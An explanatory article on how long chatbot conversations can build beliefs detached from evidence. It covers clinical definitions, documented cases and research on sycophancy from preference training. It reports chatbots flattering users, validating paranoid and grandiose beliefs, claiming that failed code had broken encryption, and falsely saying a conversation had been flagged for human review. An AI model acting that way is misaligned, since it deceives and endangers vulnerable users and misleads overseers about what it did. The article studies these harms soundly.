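# How conversations with AI chatbots can build and sustain beliefs detached from evidence

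## Beliefs, evidence and chatbots: the background

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, has the most users; others include Claude, Gemini and Replika. People mostly use chatbots for practical help with a letter, a recipe or a piece of code. Some also think aloud with them for hours at a time over many weeks, and a number of these users have become firmly convinced of things that nothing outside the conversation supports. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) lists the themes that recur in published accounts, which are that the user has discovered something new about the world, or that the chatbot is a kind of deity, is in love with the user, or is spying. Psychiatrists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how far chatbots help to produce such beliefs rather than merely being present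 while they form.

A belief is detached from evidence when its strength no longer responds to checks from outside the conversation, such as the opinion of someone who knows the field, a written record, a measurement or a failed prediction. This kind of checking is usually called reality testing. How odd a belief sounds is a poor guide to whether it is detached. AI systems have produced real mathematical breakthroughs, so a stranger who writes that a chatbot helped to settle a famous conjecture may be right, and the only way to find out is to check the proof. An ordinary-sounding belief can be detached too. Someone who suspects a colleague of reading their email, and could not be reassured by any finding, holds a belief detached from evidence even if colleagues do sometimes read each other's email.

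### Speculation, conspiracy belief, overvalued idea, delusion

People often confuse four states of mind that psychiatrists and philosophers distinguish. The suspicion that a phone listens to its owner can illustrate all four.

A speculation is an idea that someone thinks might be true and is ready to check. For example, a woman sees an advertisement for tents an hour after talking about camping and wonders whether her phone overheard her. She switches off the microphone for two weeks, but the advertisements keep appearing, so she drops the idea.

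A conspiracy belief is the belief that a group secretly coordinated to bring something about, for example that phone makers and advertisers agreed to record every customer and hide it. Many people may share such a belief, some conspiracies are real, and holding a conspiracy belief is not in itself a sign of illness. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* (2022), a literature review, found that conspiracy believers gain an in-group of like-minded people. A person with a paranoid delusion is usually alone in believing it, and is almost always the only target of the supposed plot. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (2024) proposes that conspiracy beliefs grow out of mistrust of the sources most people rely on, whereas delusions grow out of an abnormal experience.

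The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke coined the term "overvalued idea" in 1892 for patients whose beliefs dominated their lives without being delusions. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an understandable belief, in keeping with the person's own values, that carries far too much emotional weight and comes to rule their thought and behaviour. A man who spends his evenings and savings campaigning against phones that listen to their owners, and who has lost friends over it, fits this definition if he can still follow an objection and minds when people disagree. Whether he minds matters to clinicians because, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), people with overvalued ideas tend to care a good deal about what others think, while people with delusions are more often indifferent. Overvalued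 ideas also develop gradually, while delusions usually begin suddenly.

The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the light of conflicting evidence. For example, a man might be certain that his phone records him alone, on the orders of a former employer. When a technician takes the phone apart and finds nothing, the man concludes that the technician works for the employer. Textbook examples are often stranger, such as the man in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. But a delusion does not have to be strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can have the delusion of being an unrecognised genius, or of having an unfaithful spouse, and that the belief may happen to be true.

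Delusion is harder to define than the examples suggest. An older tradition, which *Understanding delusions* (2009) traces to the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, defined a delusion as a belief that is held with extraordinary conviction, impervious to argument and impossible in content. The DSM-5 wording keeps imperviousness to argument but does not require the content to be impossible. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that a delusion can lack any of the three features, and that such definitions do not cleanly separate delusion from superstition, religious experience or overvalued ideas. Clinicians have also used a social test, under which a belief that others share is generally not a delusion. Kristinsdottir and colleagues argue that the internet has made this test much less clear, because people with almost any eccentric idea can now find a community that shares it.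 Chatbots make the test even harder to apply, because a user can get agreement from one when nobody else holds the belief.

By definition, outside checks can change a speculation but not a delusion. They may or may not change a conspiracy belief or an overvalued idea, so a person may hold a belief detached from evidence, and act on it with serious consequences, without having any mental illness.

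### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. The model computes a probability for each candidate, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It bases these calculations on the context, the text it processes before each reply. The context contains the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the service, any stored memory of earlier conversations and, if the chatbot can search the web, the search results.

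The context therefore contains both the user's guesses and the chatbot's earlier replies, and the next reply builds on both. The basic procedure does not mark which sentences are verified and which are hunches. The context also shapes the role the chatbot plays. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes the chatbot's behaviour as role-play, a description that does not require human-like abilities. The chatbot starts every conversation as a polite and helpful assistant, but the user's messages can move it, on purpose or by accident, into a very different role.

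A model trained only to continue text is an unreliable assistant, so developers add preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. In the common version, people compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores from the second model, which can score far more replies than people could.

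Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In a simple case, a user asks for the capital of Australia, receives the correct answer, Canberra, and writes back that it is surely Sydney; the chatbot apologises and changes its answer. Praise for a hopeless business plan is sycophancy as well, though there is no single correct answer to measure it against. Engineers distinguish it from what they call hallucination, a fluent false statement that needs no prompting from the user's opinions. The two can combine, as when a chatbot makes up a reference in support of something the user plainly hopes is true. (The clinical sense of hallucination, hearing or seeing what is not there, has nothing to do with this.)

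### From an editorial to a clinical literature

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He hypothesised that conversation with a chatbot could worsen delusions in people already prone to psychosis. According to Augustin and colleagues, he reasoned that the exchanges feel realistic and that the technology is obscure enough that people can become suspicious about how it works. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, also reports an argument based on cognitive dissonance, the strain of feeling that a person is at the other end while knowing that there is none.

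Østergaard had no patients to describe, so he invented examples. In one, a person stays up all night with a chatbot, arrives at a hypothesis for cutting carbon that will save the planet, and emails it to Al Gore. Østergaard had tried the chatbots himself. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he calls the original idea a "gut feeling".

During 2025 the *New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and the *Wall Street Journal* published accounts of users whose beliefs had grown more extreme over long conversations with chatbots. Some of these cases ended in death. Østergaard was meanwhile hearing from chatbot users and, more often, from their relatives. In a second editorial that year, he asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patient, interviews with people who had had such an episode, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood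 and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot. He told Aarhus University that he was quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it.

Clinicians published the first case report in December 2025. In February 2026, Kumari and Otermans wrote in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that the phenomenon was "no longer just a hypothesis". This slightly overstates their evidence, which was still mostly media reports and personal stories, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied how common the phenomenon is in a population. In June, Augustin and colleagues listed eight key works. Five are viewpoints or theoretical papers, one of which includes a simulation and another a synthesis of 20 cases from the media. Of the other three, one is a case report and two analyse real conversations on a large scale. In May, Nielsen and Osler had found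 no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentary. That assessment is too severe given the two conversation studies, although message logs alone do not provide a diagnosis.

### The dispute over the name

Newspapers settled on "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis". Neither term is a diagnosis, and many researchers avoid both.

Some critics object to the word "psychosis" because it normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London who has collected cases from the media, says in Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) that they show delusions but not the other two symptoms. His colleague James MacCabe told *WIRED* that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better term, a proposal relayed in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In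 *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) agree that hallucinations are uncommon, but think the bizarre beliefs and possible social withdrawal resemble schizophrenia. Press accounts are weak evidence on this question because journalists do not carry out psychiatric examinations.

The label is also too broad. Nielsen and Osler criticise a published definition that counts the onset or worsening of any psychological or psychiatric symptom after intense or prolonged use of AI. By that standard, an anxious person who sleeps worse after weeks of chatbot use would have AI psychosis, despite knowing that the worry is excessive. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, complains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that any case that involves AI at all now gets the name. He worries about people whose illness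 a chatbot may really have set off, because their cases are overlooked among the rest.

Patients have long built the technology of the day into their delusions, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) places chatbots after radio, television and online platforms in this history. Nielsen and Osler cite the 1810 case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. In their view, delusions about chatbots have new content but an old form. Augustin and colleagues accept the history but suspect, as a working hypothesis, that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they add new material to the belief with every reply, whereas a delusion about a radio needed no contribution from the radio. Torous, a clinician, says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but he cannot say the same of a chatbot.

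"AI-induced psychosis" sounds more exact but raises a worse problem, because it asserts a cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to saying "job loss psychosis", as if one event could explain an illness that usually also requires a predisposition. They add that if chatbots could cause psychosis on their own, there should be far more cases, given how many people use them. Their objection to the term doesn't depend on this second argument, which is weak because nobody has measured the rate of such cases and an uncommon effect would be easy to miss.

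A frightening label may also keep people from telling a relative or a doctor what has been happening. Nielsen and Osler concede, however, that an alarming term draws public attention and puts pressure on the companies. Some researchers keep the existing names but disclaim their implications. Tong and colleagues retain "AI-induced psychosis" as a working term and say they do not mean "induced" as a causal claim. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use "AI psychosis" only as a description. Headlines that use these terms tend to omit such disclaimers.

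Augustin and colleagues' term, "AI-associated delusion", avoids most of these difficulties. It means a persistent false belief that a person develops or elaborates through sustained exchange with a chatbot. It names the one symptom that the accounts share, without implying a cause. But "delusion" is still a clinical word, and some of the people in these accounts may never have met the criteria for one. Tong and colleagues allow that some cases are overvalued ideas that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced. "Belief detached from evidence" is a wider term that also covers these cases.

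### Three questions for the evidence

Whether chatbots "cause delusions" is too coarse a question to settle. It contains three narrower ones, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

A few thoroughly documented cases could show that conversation with a chatbot can help to build a belief detached from evidence in someone who did not hold it before. For each case, investigators would need to have the complete chat log and know the person's medical history.

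Chat logs, formal models and experiments can each help explain what sustains a belief once it has begun. Chat logs show the order in which the user and chatbot introduced and strengthened each claim. Formal models show which assumptions are enough to turn a guess into a certainty. In experiments, researchers can vary how agreeable the chatbot is while holding everything else constant, which they can't do in a case history.

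Collecting more cases will not show how often chatbots amplify existing symptoms or trigger new ones. Even if chatbots were harmless, some of their hundreds of millions of users would fall ill in any given month, and many of those people would have been talking to a chatbot beforehand. Measuring the effect requires comparing the rate of illness among users with the rate among similar people who used chatbots less or not at all. After reading the news reports, Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston. The wave did not come, and he now thinks that cases in which a chatbot sets off a new psychosis are very rare. His clinical impression cannot replace a count, but it is a reason not to estimate frequency from the number of newspaper stories.

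## Documented cases, from first question to full story

Most published accounts of AI-associated delusions are based on what users or their relatives remember. A few include the full conversation or long excerpts, so readers can see who introduced each claim and how the chatbot replied when the user had doubts. The fullest record comes from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, who spent three weeks of May 2025 believing he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

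### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Brooks gave the *New York Times* all his conversations with ChatGPT, and the newspaper used them to reconstruct what happened. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* is a licensed copy of that article. Brooks was 47, had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. For a couple of years he had asked chatbots for recipes, advice during his divorce and, once, whether a helping of shepherd's pie would kill his dog. The answers always seemed right to him, and his trust grew.

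On 6 May, Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, regards that reply as the turning point. ChatGPT's answers had been fairly straightforward and accurate until then, but afterwards they were full of flattery.

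By the end of the day, ChatGPT had called Brooks's vague idea about mathematics and time "revolutionary". Brooks was sceptical, and at midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Because the name "temporal math" was already taken, Brooks and ChatGPT settled on "chronoarithmics", in an exchange that Futurism quotes. The theory's central idea was that numbers are not static but "emerge" over time.

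Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. ChatGPT suggested uses for the theory in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks asked for proof, it wrote programs meant to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, said that language models asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". He also found that the material blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, and Brooks did not have the training to notice either problem.

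The false result seemed to show that Brooks, a recruiter, could break standard encryption. That would put the world's computer security in danger, so he set out to warn people. ChatGPT drafted the warnings and advised him to call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. The lack of other replies could have given Brooks reason to doubt the discovery, but ChatGPT told him the others were silent because the findings were so serious. When he wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it answered that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable".

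More inventions followed, including a levitation machine, a method of talking to animals and a force-field vest that Brooks thought he could build for $400. Steven Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript from Brooks and studied it in full. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to take signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. By this time Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little, neglecting his work and smoking more cannabis than usual. Some of his friends, including his best friend of 20 years, got caught up in the discovery too. They worried about him, but they were also encouraging him when they might have talked him out of it.

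The conversation took 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He was plainly trying to test the belief, but he kept asking the chatbot that had helped create it.

Adler also tried to measure the agreement by running part of the transcript through classifiers, automatic text-labelling programs that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers labelled more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that the user was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that these percentages come from a sample of 200 messages.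 They fit the reporters' reading of the transcript, but judging how unusual the conversation was would also require the figures for ordinary chats.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt his discovery when none of the experts he had contacted answered him. He asked ChatGPT whether it might all be a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used at work, which put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took Gemini's answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that none of the work was real.

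The reporters tested whether Gemini was simply more sceptical than ChatGPT. They gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, each of fewer than 20 messages, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had. In one excerpt Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, and both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The reporters' explanation is that Gemini had helped Brooks because he presented the whole fantastic story in his first message, whereas ChatGPT had arrived at it piece by piece. The test was small and used the versions offered to software developers rather than the consumer apps, but it suggests that the two chatbots had responded differently because of the messages each had been given.

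Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had escalated the conversation, and a few hours later it said that several "critical flags" had been submitted and that the session was awaiting human review. None of this was true, and ChatGPT had no ability to make such a report. Nolan (2025) writes in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the messages were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. ChatGPT made these claims after admitting that the mathematics was false, so the admission had not made its next replies more reliable. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

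When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff that he had suffered serious psychological harm, the reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks told Michigan Public that he had suicidal thoughts after he realized his beliefs were false, and that he was in therapy.

Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She also pointed to his cannabis use, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replies that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. But Vasan judged from a transcript, and the therapist met Brooks only after he had recovered. For most of the three weeks, his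 belief was certainly detached from evidence. However, he sought a second opinion and changed his mind when he got one, which counts against calling the belief a delusion in the strict sense.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and the restaurant receipt

Unlike Brooks, who began with a question about pi, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, seems to have begun with a suspicion. Newser's *This Tragic Murder-Suicide Has an AI Component*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, reports that he moved into his mother's home in 2018 after his divorce and that his career fell apart in 2021. The *Journal* also reported a suicide attempt in 2019 and trouble with the police over alcohol. After an arrest for drink-driving in February 2025, he told ChatGPT that the town was out to get him, and it reportedly agreed. That spring he became convinced that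 his mother, the neighbours and local businesses were conspiring against him.

Soelberg called the chatbot "Bobby" and asked it to interpret things for him. In the best-known example, he uploaded a receipt from a Chinese restaurant so that ChatGPT could look for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt deserved "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and pointed out symbols that, according to PhilSTAR Life, supposedly stood for his mother and a demon. Anyone can attach a meaning to the abbreviations and numbers on a receipt, and Soelberg's request already assumed that there was something to find, so the analysis was almost certain to find something. Brooks's encryption test also produced only the appearance of evidence, since ChatGPT reported success when its programs had not succeeded.

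ChatGPT also assured Soelberg that he was sane. In July he had more than 60 uploads on Instagram and YouTube that showed his conversations, which he described as part of an "awakening". In early August he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the Online News Association, the *Journal*'s reporters found dozens of hours of this material online after a tip from a local resident. The material includes only what Soelberg chose to publish, and he may have left out replies that contradicted him.

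Most of the rest of the story comes from a lawsuit, and so from one side of a legal dispute. *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in December 2025. According to CBS News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. The suit claims that the conversations convinced Soelberg that he had made the chatbot conscious and that he had a "divine instrument system" in his neck and brain, connected with a divine mission (Carrier Management, 2025). It also accuses Altman of overriding safety objections to bring the product to market.

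The estate also alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history (Fortune, 2025). That history is the most important evidence in the case about who built the story, because it could show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first described his mother as an enemy, and whether ChatGPT ever objected. The published excerpts show only that ChatGPT often agreed with him, and in detail.

### A patient looking for her brother

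No public record shows that doctors examined Brooks or Soelberg while their beliefs were forming. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, had a patient's chat logs and her medical history. Their report, *"You're Not Crazy"*, describes a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, but she had never had psychosis or mania. She had a good understanding of how language models work and had worked with them, though not with chatbots.

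Ms. A first used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after a long stretch on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. She used it for everyday tasks and to try to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more and more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy".

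In this conversation, ChatGPT raised the first doubts, warning the woman that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her she could use emerging "digital resurrection tools" to build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more certain that she could reach her brother, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," and she acted on this encouragement despite the earlier warnings.

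A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. The delusions disappeared while she was taking one of them, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, now using it for a kind of therapy and calling it Alfred, after Batman's butler. It was running on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, when she had again lost sleep because of travel, the belief about her brother returned, and she also came to believe that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, recovered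 on cariprazine and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped to form the delusion in the first episode. The second arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they say suggests that the chatbot's role may be more coincidental than causal. Lost sleep and a stimulant preceded both episodes, and Ms. A described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking. However, in the second episode she could draw on the belief about her brother from the first. The relapse shows that she could fall ill again without much agreement from a chatbot, but not whether she would have had this delusion, or any, if the first conversation had gone differently.

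### A manic episode after psilocybin

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events is clearer, because the illness has an obvious cause other than the chatbot. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked intensively with ChatGPT to integrate the experience, as he put it, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

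The transcript he gave the clinicians starts with questions about magic mushrooms and how they might "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT replied very enthusiastically, with brief cautions. Later he asked whether he had "completed life", and it told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted, but added that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also sensibly told him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

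ChatGPT was least helpful when the man came closest to the right explanation, by asking what mania was. It answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This made his asking a reason to think he was well. Brooks had received similar reassurance at midnight on his first day. In the emergency department the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly because of ChatGPT's advice, and doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

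On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote a care plan that included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned and the grandiose ideas receded. He later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit, where he refused olanzapine but still recovered. He had also stopped taking psychedelics, was sleeping and had little contact with the chatbot, so it is unclear which of these helped him recover. Shah and Morrin consider his drug use the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient himself thinks that psychosis made him vulnerable and that technology amplified it. He also recalls that when he gave the same prompt to a different language model, it suggested he speak to a doctor. If he entered it without the earlier conversation, this may be the same effect the reporters found with Gemini.

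### Do the cases follow a common course?

Hamilton Morrin's group looked for a pattern across cases, most of them from the press. Their paper in *Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20 cases. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a related conference abstract based on about 15 cases, describes a frequent progression from practical use to fixation, during which the chatbot's agreement and its memory of earlier chats strengthen the user's conviction. The researchers sort the resulting beliefs into spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic or other attachment to an AI.

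Brooks fits the progression almost exactly, going from recipes to pi to a world-saving mission, and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats had arrived three months before. His belief fits the themes less neatly because it was about mathematics, though the mission had a messianic side. Soelberg fits the themes better, since he believed that the chatbot was conscious and that he had a divine mission, if the lawsuit is right. However, the persecution that dominated his story is not itself one of the three themes, and his years of instability and early complaints about the town make it doubtful that harmless practical use came first. Ms. A went from everyday tasks to a delusion within about two nights, so she hardly had a separate stage of practical use, and her belief that a dead relative could speak through a machine doesn't quite match any of the themes. The man who had taken psilocybin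 matches the spiritual theme. He had used AI at home and at work for years, but the drugs came between that ordinary use and the fixation.

The progression therefore describes some cases well, but not every user goes through it. It may also look clearer in retrospect than it did at the time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical commentary, describes a minority of users as drifting towards such convictions over days or weeks, seldom with a single tipping point. Toner knew how Brooks's conversation ended, so she could pick out the reply that changed it, which at the time was only a compliment about an idle remark.

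Interviews give some independent support for the early part of the progression. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had begun with practical tasks such as productivity or creative work, then drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Often, user and chatbot developed a complex project or theory together while the chatbot praised the user, who came to see it as an "intellectual authority". Several came to think the system was alive. Some published the work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and participants also described lost sleep, lost money and damaged relationships. This is close to Brooks's experience. But all nine had concluded that something had gone wrong, so the interviews leave out people who still believe their story, as Soelberg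 apparently did to the end. The participants were also recalling events that they had since come to see differently.

All of these cases were selected in some way. Brooks came to the newspaper's attention through a Reddit post, Soelberg through a killing, and the two patients through a hospital. Nobody writes an article about a person who asks about pi, receives a compliment and ends the conversation. The cases show that chatbots have encouraged beliefs of this sort, at length and against the user's own doubts, but not how often this happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examines a larger set of logs, from 19 users, which helps establish the order of events but not how common they are.

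The cases do not isolate a cause either, because each person had at least one other risk factor. Three of the four lacked sleep, which can bring on mania or psychosis without any chatbot. But Brooks and Ms. A lost sleep because they were up talking to one, so the hours they spent with the chatbot could have contributed, as well as what it wrote.

Sometimes the illness clearly comes first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission" when he entered a programme for first-episode psychosis. The paper first mentions that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot after it reports six weeks of treatment with limited improvement. A journalist who met him at that point, with only the chats to go on, might have thought this was another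 case that began with a conversation.

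## Why chatbots agree, and why confident agreement is believed

ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks every time he asked for a reality check. Those replies could affect him only if ChatGPT kept agreeing and he took its agreement for an informed opinion. Much of the agreement comes from how chatbots are trained. People believe it partly because they read a chatbot's text as they would a person's.

### How ratings become agreement

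Suppose a man shows a chatbot his poem. One possible reply calls the poem moving and quotes its best line, while another points out that the rhymes are forced. A rater compares the two and picks the kinder one. If raters do this even slightly more often than not, the reward model, a second model used in preference training, will score praise a little higher, even for poems that no rater has read. Training the chatbot on those scores then makes it more likely to praise. Because the reward model learns from which replies people pick, it can give a high score to a reply that is pleasing but not good.

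Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure".

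To find out whether human ratings encouraged this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

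Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply shows more of the feature. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a well-written reply that agreed with the user and others that corrected them. The model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions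 got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so they had no pride at stake when a persuasive reply misled them.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model, but other kinds decreased when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Sycophancy was also present before this training began, so the earlier stages, in which a model learns from ordinary text and sample answers, probably contribute as well.

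Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic ratings, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a set of ratings from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. Raters in the five-country set slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

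These results weaken the idea that models learn to flatter simply because people like flattery. They also suggest that if most users in a set of ratings are right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. It can then agree with a user who is wrong.

Developers increasingly use a language model to rate replies against written criteria, and these criteria can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for pleasant-sounding values. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy. For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained one version of a small model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After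 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore demonstrates a possible cause of inappropriate agreement, but does not show how much it contributes to such agreement in commercial chatbots.

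### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company said 500 million people were using each week. The new version's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

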